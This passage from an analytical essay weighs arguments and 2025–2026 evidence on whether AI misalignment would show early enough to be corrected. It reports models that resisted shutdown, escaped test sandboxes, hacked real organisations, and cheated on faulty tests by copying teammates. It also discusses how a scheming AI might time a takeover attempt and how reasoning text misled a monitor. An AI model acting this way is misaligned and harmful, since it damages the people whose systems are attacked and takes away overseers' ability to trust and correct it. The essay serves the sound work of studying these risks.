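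Soares says the details are fanciful, so the story is not evidence that this will happen. It also makes the substantial assumption that the AI's problem-solving habits carry over to new kinds of problem while its aversion to deception does not. That could well be true, since developers need general problem-solving and may train honesty only on recognisable cases. But it is an empirical question, and an AI that had learned a broad concern for keeping people informed might notice what the route through the network was for. The researcher Mark Xu asked Soares why the AI would need anything as elaborate as a network when there might be simpler ways round the block, and Soares thought this was a fair question. Xu also pointed out that many researchers hope to train AI to report its own reasoning faithfully, which is more ambitious than penalising deception. Soares replied that shallow training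 would have the same weakness there, because an AI can understand its reasoning without caring about reporting it.

### Where an AI's abilities come from

Current language models already finish long tasks, and they mostly seem willing to take instructions. If skill brought stubbornness as directly as the obstacle argument suggests, one might expect them to be more stubborn. Byrnes's explanation in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) is reassuring about these models but alarming about later ones.

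Byrnes argues that when the language models he was describing write a sentence that forms part of a skilful plan, they do so because a person would have written something similar in that situation. The first stage of training turns what a model reads directly into what it does. People who write something kind are usually not hiding a ruthless scheme, so a model that imitates them usually isn't either.

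He invents an example in which a model has to write a difficult proof. Before training, its chance of success is 10⁻⁵⁰. Imitating text raises this to 0.1%, training on people's preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Imitation improves the chance by 47 factors of ten and the later training by only about two and a half, so imitation supplies roughly 95% of the improvement measured this way. The later training mostly selects among things the model can already do.

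A system that learned everything from reward would be different. Byrnes imagines it watching a man wait in a queue and get ice cream. It learns that waiting in the queue leads to ice cream, but this doesn't make it want to join unless it already likes ice cream. In the same way, it could learn from watching people what kindness achieves without becoming kind. Byrnes expects advanced AI to be a new kind of system that is closer to this, and more like MuZero than a chatbot. He expects it to treat people as another part of its surroundings to exploit, unless someone finds a reward that makes it value kindness for its own sake. He thinks this is possible and is working on it, but no one has done it yet.

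Much of this is a forecast about a kind of AI that does not exist. The part about language models is easier to test, because Byrnes says that people should worry more as reinforcement learning supplies more of a model's ability. Developers have since come to rely more on reinforcement learning. He would expect the increase in reward-seeking during o3's training, though the small study of Olmo found no such increase. Neither study measured whether the models became harder to correct, as they should if the obstacle argument is right. A direct test would give long tasks to models from different stages of reinforcement learning, interrupt the models halfway, and record how often they tried to carry on.

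### Strange motives and safe behaviour

The pessimists accept that training produces heuristics. Gillen and Barnett expect the inside of a powerful AI to be a mess, like the human mind. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect training to leave a complicated tangle of drives. Shah described a similar system in 2019 and thought it might be half-hearted and easy to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system will have goals alien to people and will kill everyone in pursuit of them.

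Yudkowsky and Soares argue in part that among many drives, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so that more matter and energy would always let the AI satisfy it a little better. Carlsmith replies that one such drive need not decide what the AI does. The AI may also be fairly content with its options under human control, averse to the methods a takeover would need, or afraid of failing. An open-ended drive would lead it to attempt a takeover only if success were so easy that the AI gave up almost nothing by trying. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume something close to this, which he considers a poor assumption for systems of intermediate ability whose opportunities people can still restrict.

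His main reply is that an AI's motives can be strange and still safe if they lead to safe behavior in the situations that matter. Suppose one AI is safe because it cares about honesty, which stops it from seizing power. A second AI cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI is dangerous only if those cases include one where it could do great harm. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether an odd hypothetical statement would count as a lie, but that doesn't mean we should expect either of them to commit fraud.

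Carlsmith compares this with recognising pictures of cats. A program can do this reliably, even for unfamiliar photographs, although it recognises them in an inhuman way and certain doctored images fool it. Finding the most cat-like image possible is harder, because the search goes to extremes where a small flaw in the program's concept of a cat makes a large difference. An AI that shaped the whole future according to its values would be like that search, so small flaws in its values could be disastrous. An AI that only has to recognise and refuse attempts to take over is more like the program that recognises cats. Carlsmith suspects that a motive to refuse such attempts leaves more room for error, though he would like to see more rigorous arguments.

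His evidence is that current models often behave well in situations unlike their training. They have also deceived people and resisted shutdown, but he thinks they did so mostly for recognisable aims, such as being helpful or completing a task. This counts against the idea that they already have alien long-term goals. It is less reassuring about the obstacle argument, because an AI that resists shutdown to complete its task is behaving as Soares predicted.

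Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith thinks developers could avoid much of that change by making an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then training and testing it at its new level before giving it more freedom. He admits that this would fail if the AI were deliberately deceiving its testers. He also considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien motives, and hopes that less capable systems can help researchers find a better approach first.

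His position is therefore much less optimistic than the claim that AI is safe by default, because it depends on alignment work. Developers would have to restrict what their systems can do, look for flaws in the systems' motives and prepare to change methods.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own AI work critics say will destroy the world, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with theory and parables instead of evidence. Carlsmith similarly complains that pessimists tend to treat AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence, but not its good behaviour. He proposes training an AI to choose acceptable actions from one range of options and then testing what it chooses from a very different range. Researchers could start now with harmless options, but they could not safely include a real opportunity to take control, so they would still have to judge how far the results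 apply to one.

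## Whether failures are scattered or consistent

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about what a capable AI would pursue if its training went wrong. It might pursue nothing in particular and make unrelated mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file in one job and misreading a request in the next.

### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, argued in an essay that agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent, an idea he called the hot mess theory. His example was people, who are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet but constantly undermine their own plans. In his view, the usual story of AI catastrophe assumes instead that a superintelligent machine would pursue one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He also thought that unexpected behavior in language models almost never came from a clear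 goal of their own, and seemed to depend more on chance or small changes in wording.

He tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning, none of whom knew his hypothesis. Some of them listed 60 organisms, well-known people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how rarely the entity undermines itself. Among living creatures, organisations and machines alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

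Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and it is weak evidence. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and he acknowledged that they might have mistaken behaviour they didn't understand for incoherence. Readers in the LessWrong discussion of the essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, added that a thermostat looks perfectly coherent only because it does one thing. One suggested that organisations become famous by being either clever or well coordinated, so the two qualities could seem to trade off among famous organisations even if they are unrelated.

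A more serious objection is that an incoherent agent can still be dangerous to a weaker one. One reader rewrote the essay for amoebas, who are reassured by how incoherent humans are. People still kill amoebas with bleach, usually without noticing. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this objection by suggesting that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total ability rises tenfold while that share falls from 80% to 40%, effective ability still rises fivefold. The survey could not show whether total ability rises faster than coherence falls.

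### Splitting an error in two

The essay's footnotes restate the theory in terms of bias and variance, the statistical terms for consistent and scattered error. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues set out to measure both in language models. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author.

They gave a model the same question many times. For a question with a numerical answer, bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average. Together they make up the average squared error:

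error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 0. The three models below have the same total error but make different kinds of mistake.

| The model's answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
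| 1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 nine times in ten, otherwise −1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |

The researchers calculated error-incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. For multiple-choice questions, whose answers are not numbers, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with the correct answer. They calculated error-incoherence from these probabilities in two ways and got similar results.

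The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, tried to fix real software problems, and answered safety questions on subjects such as being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or problem. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance reflects how much those examples affected a model's answers.

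### What the experiments found

Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions on a software problem. This is the study's most consistent result, but the evidence from the multiple-choice safety questions is weaker, because those results were noisier and the paper's appendix leaves out question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

The effect of model size depended on difficulty. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Bias and variance both fell with size in every group, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly, so it made up a growing share of the error.

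The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. The LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, noting that Google's Gemma 3 models became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions and only slightly more incoherent on the hardest. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent, which is a fairer summary.

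They also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. RobertM replied that the smaller networks were aiming at the right point but were bad at reaching it, so the experiment reveals little about an AI with bad aims.

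Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to science questions reduced error-incoherence, as theory predicts. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. If a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging 30 answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to about 9%, but the squared bias is still 0.1. An agent often can't use this method, because it can't repeat an irreversible action 30 times and average the results.

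Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't consider such an AI safe. But they think an AI might well consistently pursue goals that developers reward by mistake.

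They also offer a theoretical reason to expect scattered failures. A language model's text and actions trace a path through a huge space of possible states, and almost none of the systems that could trace such a path would pursue a fixed goal. RobertM's post includes a good reply, written by Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none of those systems would write grammatical English either, but training reliably produces ones that do.

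### Whether long reasoning causes scattered errors

Difficulty could explain the link between reasoning length and error-incoherence, because models reason longer about harder questions and their answers vary more when they are unsure. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length, so both groups faced the same questions. The groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent. The same was true of software problems when they split the attempts by number of actions.

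This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not every version. One critic suggested that a long argument can make almost any of the possible answers look plausible, while a short one can do this for only a few. If so, the questions themselves would make longer attempts end in more varied answers, whichever model was answering. Attempts may also become long because the model is already lost.

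A better way to test whether long reasoning causes inconsistent answers is to make a model reason for longer. Hägele and colleagues did this with the settings that control how much a model reasons, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself made answers inconsistent, error-incoherence should have risen. Unusually long reasoning therefore looks more like a sign of inconsistency than its cause, although the companies do not publish how these settings work.

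*Latent Coherence* (2026) reports no link between the length of a model's reasoning and another kind of consistency, whether its probability judgements fit together. Within each of seven leading models, the correlation between reasoning length and coherence was measured across different wordings of a question. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero.

### Scattered answers and scattered aims

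RobertM's main complaint was that "incoherent" normally describes someone who is muddled, but the paper uses it for the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 is almost perfect, yet its error-incoherence is nearly 100%. One of the researchers partly agreed in the comments, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

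The difference matters most on tests that an agent either passes or fails. If it fails a test with probability q, the error is q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q). Error-incoherence on that test is therefore 1 − q, the pass rate. An agent that fails every time has an error-incoherence of 0, even if it writes 30 programs that each break for a different reason. An agent that deliberately sabotages one program in ten, picking which ones at random to avoid detection, has an error-incoherence of 90%, although its aim never changes. A reader of RobertM's post made a related point about games such as poker, where the best strategy is partly random.

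Another critic pointed out that the measure counts failures with different causes together. Suppose an agent changes a database without backing it up. It may have lost track of an instruction from hours earlier, failed to check whether a backup existed, or understood the danger but given speed too much weight. Only the last is a problem with its values. Researchers could tell these causes apart by repeating the instruction just before the risky step, or by giving the agent a way to ask questions, and seeing which failures disappear. The critic expected lost instructions to explain most of the scattered failures, but this is still a guess.

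A model's answers to test questions can also vary while its aims stay the same. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) identify two reasons in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*: a question may be ambiguous, or the model may have to choose when it has no preference. In one earlier experiment, GPT-4o had seemed to have unstable preferences, but when researchers added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. Hägele and colleagues' most striking illustration is a two-option question about disconnection, on which Sonnet 4 switched answers in almost every attempt. They chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the set. Ambiguity or a lack of preference might explain the switching.

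Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions designed to avoid both problems, such as whether someone who has had four beers can drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model group the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the score is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

and e^H is the effective number of positions. An even split between two positions gives 2, and a split of 19 to 1 gives about 1.2. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged 1.06. Each gave a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

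Models with narrow extra training did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code claimed five incompatible identities when asked who it was. This complicates the evidence from earlier experiments in which such training seemed to make a model malicious in general, because a model that switches between characters may not have a lasting malicious aim. The insecure-code model had also become worse at arithmetic, so some of its contradictions may reflect lost ability. However, other narrowly trained models contradicted themselves without any such loss.

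Hägele and colleagues studied errors on hard tasks, while Graham and colleagues chose questions with clear answers, so these results do not refute the earlier study. They show that current models can answer questions about values consistently even if their answers to difficult science questions vary. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier study's raw data and report that most conventional measures of consistency improve with model size.

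### What a falling error can leave behind

Error-incoherence can rise because a model is improving. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.01 and 0.04. Variance makes up 50% of the small model's error and 80% of the larger one's, so error-incoherence has risen, although both kinds of error have fallen and bias, the consistent kind, has fallen more. The larger model does better on these tasks. But if people give it a thousand times as many jobs and more control over important systems, its few remaining consistent errors could do more harm than all the smaller model's consistent errors.

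The tests may also miss the consistent errors that matter most. The schemer, which does good work now to protect a distant goal, would answer science questions as well as it could and make only unintended mistakes. Its errors would therefore look as scattered as a harmless model's, and the tests included no opportunity to seize power.

One reader argued that the paper is relevant to a common pessimistic view, which holds that training produces a powerful general ability to achieve goals before it produces the right goal. Such a system should usually fail in a consistent direction, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. If capable systems mostly fail in scattered ways, that is some evidence against this view. The argument is reasonable for a system that acts on its wrong goal during the test, but it gives little reassurance about one that waits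 until after the test.

### Newer models and repeated mistakes

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in mid-2025, so the models they tested are now well behind the strongest. Later studies cover newer models but measure different things. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. An agent that passes a task with probability p scores (2p − 1)² for consistency, so it gets 1 if it always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time.

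Consistency had improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This broadly fits the idea that scale alone does not remove scattered behaviour, though the score counts consistent success as well as consistent failure. The agents tended to use similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. This could happen if they had the same aim each time but improvised how to reach it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a perfectly consistent agent could still pursue goals its users did not intend.

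On easy problems, the remaining failures can be highly consistent. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers, then gave them to three small models that almost always answered correctly. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of a Qwen model's failures came when the recipe's ratio included a single cup of water. The model tended to convert the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem did not call for. Taking a majority vote among many attempts removed the random slips but left these errors.

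The Qwen model's mistake looks like a heuristic applied where it does not belong. It recurs whenever the same detail appears, but it serves no goal. Similarly, the chess network Leela favors quiet moves, so in a given position it rejects the same winning sacrifice every time. A system made of heuristics can therefore fail consistently on one question while its failures across different questions have nothing in common. Error-incoherence compares only repeated attempts at the same question. To tell whether an AI is pursuing a wrong goal, researchers would also need to check whether its errors in many different situations push towards the same result.

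### Scattered errors and longer tasks

Longer time horizons don't contradict the suggestion that AI is becoming less coherent, though one commenter found it absurd because the industry measures progress by how long agents can stay on task. METR's time horizons measure how often agents succeed, while error-incoherence describes the failures that remain. An agent that completes most day-long jobs may still fail the rest in a different way each time.

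The growth in task length makes scattered failure less reassuring as a long-term safeguard. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it, so agents that finish long jobs must be correcting many of their errors. Companies have a strong incentive to improve this correction, because an agent that stops pursuing the task halfway through is of little use to a customer. One reader of the 2023 essay expected less coherent systems to lose out in the market for the same reason.

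Better correction removes scattered errors but may not remove consistent ones. If an agent has learned to pass tests by tampering with them, 30 attempts may all contain the same cheat. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: how far a model departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what developers intended. They worry that as models improve, the second part will account for most of the bias wherever developers specified the objective badly. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, and the growth of reward-seeking during o3's training is a reason to take that advice seriously.

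## Whether dangerous planning would show early enough to correct

A consistent fault such as learned cheating can do more harm than scattered slips, but it is also easier to find, because it keeps coming back. Shah's main reason for optimism, that AI systems will fail in small ways before they fail in fatal ones, depends on people finding such faults and correcting them. In the 2019 interview the argument had four premises:

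1. AI systems become more capable gradually, without a sudden jump.
2. Before any system attempts a catastrophic deception, weaker systems attempt smaller ones.
3. People notice these attempts and recognise them as deception.
4. Developers then repair the cause and not just the symptom.

Shah thought if AI caused human extinction, it would almost certainly do so by deceiving people, because people would switch off a system that hadn't planned for their interference. He told AI Impacts that he would be very surprised if no earlier system had tried something similar. Bergal suggested that people might see an early deception and mistake it for an ordinary malfunction in unfamiliar conditions. Shah found it strange that nobody would investigate why a system had withheld information, but he had no argument that ruled this out. He also expected deception to become easier to notice, because more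 capable systems would use more of the concepts that people use, and researchers could look for those concepts inside them.

Shah used fairness as his example of how problems get fixed. Someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers respond to a fault they know about, but it is weaker evidence about faults that developers would have to fix before continuing. Shah did not expect competition to make developers reckless, because extinction would also kill whoever was ahead.

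### A system that waits

In his later interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah cautioned that AI systems will at some point become strong enough to take over, and that a system that knows where that point lies might do nothing suspicious until it has passed it. Methods that developers have tested only on weaker systems must then still work on stronger ones. Shah thinks developers can prepare by working now on the underlying problems, such as overseeing work that people struggle to follow and interpreting what happens inside a network.

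Shah gave little weight to the good behaviour of current models. He originally worried that AI systems might produce arguments too difficult for people to check, or reason in ways too alien to monitor. In his view, current systems do neither, so success in aligning them has not yet tested the methods under the conditions where he expects trouble. The interview came out in June 2026, but Wiblin, who conducted it, says it was recorded on 4 December 2025, before any of the 2026 evidence below.

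Whether a system would wait depends partly on how long it expects to last. Take the schemer that wants control of its company's servers, and suppose that one failed attempt would end its chances. Let p be its chance of success now, q its chance at some later date, and s the probability that it will still be running with the same goal by then. It does better to act now if

p > s × q

If q is 50% and s is 90%, the system should wait until p is above 45%. If developers replace their models every few months and s is only 10%, it should act once p is above 5%, and most attempts near that threshold would fail. Rapid replacement therefore makes early warnings more likely, unless the system expects its successors to share its goal. A system that overestimates its chances would also reveal itself sooner. But the calculation gives no reason to expect a warning from a patient system that judges its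 chances well and expects to last.

### How fast ability is growing

The best outside measurement of the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

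An index that combines many benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's overall estimate is less certain, and its staff would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and they attribute most of it to AI's help with the research.

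METR also gave reasons for caution, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Even if he is right, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement because they can't see that evidence.

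By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up in the company's own work. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. An internal index built from 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

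This is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks. The later rate is about 1.3 times the earlier one, which is the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, so the data fit either a modest speed-up or none. The report also relied on a survey of 12 senior staff. That survey is open to the same objections METR raised in May, when it criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions about risk from a staff survey. The sample was small, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

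Google's leaders have since described a larger effect. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities. He has commercial reasons to say this, and he gave no measurement to support it. The size of the effect may also differ between the two companies.

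Faster progress alone does not refute the first premise. In 2019 Shah stressed that he meant gradual progress, not necessarily slow progress. He imagined AI becoming twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four, rather than making the one-week leap he feared. Nothing in METR's findings suggests such a leap. Progress can become very fast in calendar time while remaining smooth relative to the computing power and labour put into it.

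But people need calendar time to make repairs. Shah argues that developers can test models at intervals rather than before every release, because they can set their danger thresholds with a margin of safety. If progress doubles in speed, a margin that would have lasted six months lasts three. METR warns that AI-driven acceleration could make extreme and risky capabilities emerge suddenly. Shah expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as capabilities research, because the two will come to involve very similar work. He does not expect the same of governance, which requires different skills and is done by people who may not want to hand their work to AI.

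### Harm without a long-range scheme

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In September it disclosed a fourth. In each case the developers had set the model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment left it connected. In the worst case Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

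None of this needed a long-range plan. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. It identified two faults. One was recklessness, meaning that the models kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, meaning that they tended to interpret signs that they were on the real internet in whatever way let them continue. These findings cover only those four incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute's testing, which Anthropic had yet to analyse in depth.

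The incidents support the expectation that AI systems will fail in survivable ways first. Anthropic had already reported milder failures before them. One model justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical, and another searched a computer for other people's login details. Yet the company did not learn from its pre-release tests that a model would behave this badly, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

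People were also slow to notice the larger failures. The fourth incident took place in January, but nobody found it until August because the first search had missed a set of records. By then three other models had done similar things. Anthropic also misjudged the cause at first. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's mistake resembles the one Bergal had described to Shah, though the researchers first missed biased reasoning and did not establish deliberate deception.

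The same written reasoning misled an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 record. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A chain of thought can therefore make misconduct harder to spot, even if the model is not trying to hide anything. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

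Detecting dangerous behavior early helps only if someone can act on it. OpenAI was investigating dozens of incidents of its own, according to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, which cites Reuters and Bloomberg. In one, monitoring detected within minutes that an agent had escaped an isolated test and reached the internet, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept going for more than two hours.

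The follow-up tests also qualify the idea of gradual change. Anthropic put its models through simulated versions of these situations.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Tried to get out of its test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

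These rates are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. The differences still fit what Shah told 80,000 Hours. He thought an unexpected leap in ability was unlikely, but said that a model's inclination to do harm could change a lot from one model to the next, because it depends on details of the last stages of training. Tests of an earlier model may therefore give little warning about the next one's behaviour, even if ability grows smoothly.

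The newer models' lower rates suggest that Anthropic's fixes worked to some extent. But the rates are hard to interpret, because the newer models did harm in the hacking exercise only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. The exercise therefore cannot show what they would do if they mistook real surroundings for fake ones.

### Catching a cheat without stopping it

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that read one another's work, where a fault can spread even after someone has caught it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code merely to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed it, or report that the test was faulty.

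Among agents running one of OpenAI's models, 7% cheated when working alone and 94% cheated when they could read a shared record that marked a teammate's cheat as accepted. Vaid then varied only the record's description of the cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

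There are two likely reasons. First, agents treat a mark of acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. Second, the cheat shows other agents a method that passes when every honest method they have tried has failed. Rejecting the cheat withdraws the permission, but agents can still see the method.

Warnings worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. This fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. But when the warning came after the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated.

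The habit also persisted within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty. For agents that had started with an empty record, the figure was 32%. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it was 39%. Starting afresh removed most of the effect because the models' weights had never changed.

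Vaid's results are strong evidence that it is not enough to catch a bad result, label it as bad and carry on. That is a weak repair, and the results do not show that deeper ones fail, because nobody in these experiments corrected the faulty test or retrained the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a developer can evidently build a model that resists this pressure, at least in this setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so it is unclear how often cheating would start to spread in real use. Developers could still miss the problem, because testing these agents one at a time would have shown a cheating rate of 7% rather than 94%.

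### What repairs cost developers

Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 gives more direct evidence of whether developers repair causes. The company built some training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Weak evidence also suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version trained without them.

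The company now calls that a mistake. In later experiments, a copy trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic has since tried to repair the causes by removing or correcting many flawed training tasks and expanding its alignment training, although it never found a single root cause. The original choice was not obviously careless given what the staff knew. It shows that a developer that takes safety seriously may still leave out a safety measure when the evidence for it is weak and it makes the product less pleasant to use.

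Shah describes similar pressures at Google. A model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with other requirements. When a problem appears after release, his colleagues mostly add filters outside the model, because changing the model is so difficult. He says that companies do care about safety but can make only a few such improvements at a time. This casts some doubt on the fourth premise, because a filter usually blocks the bad behavior without removing its cause. Developers can fix the cause in the next model, but only if they have time before that model is powerful enough for the problem to be dangerous.

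One developer, Anthropic, did slow down late in 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

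This supports Shah's view, because a company delayed training and paused a release before any catastrophe. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The release pause also does little about the danger that concerns Shah most, since he thinks a misaligned model could more easily cause trouble inside the company, where it has more permissions.

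Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. If the report is accurate, the people closest to these systems have noticed a problem before a disaster, as Shah predicted, but disagree on whether they can fix it while they keep building.

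### What would happen without alignment work

Shah's estimate of 90% was for a world without an AI safety field, which nobody can observe. Every major developer already does alignment work, so the models people use have all had some alignment training. If they behave well, that training may have been essential or may have made little difference, and there are no models in use without it to compare them with. Bad behaviour is somewhat easier to interpret, because if a model does harm despite its alignment training, a similar model with less of it would probably have done no better.

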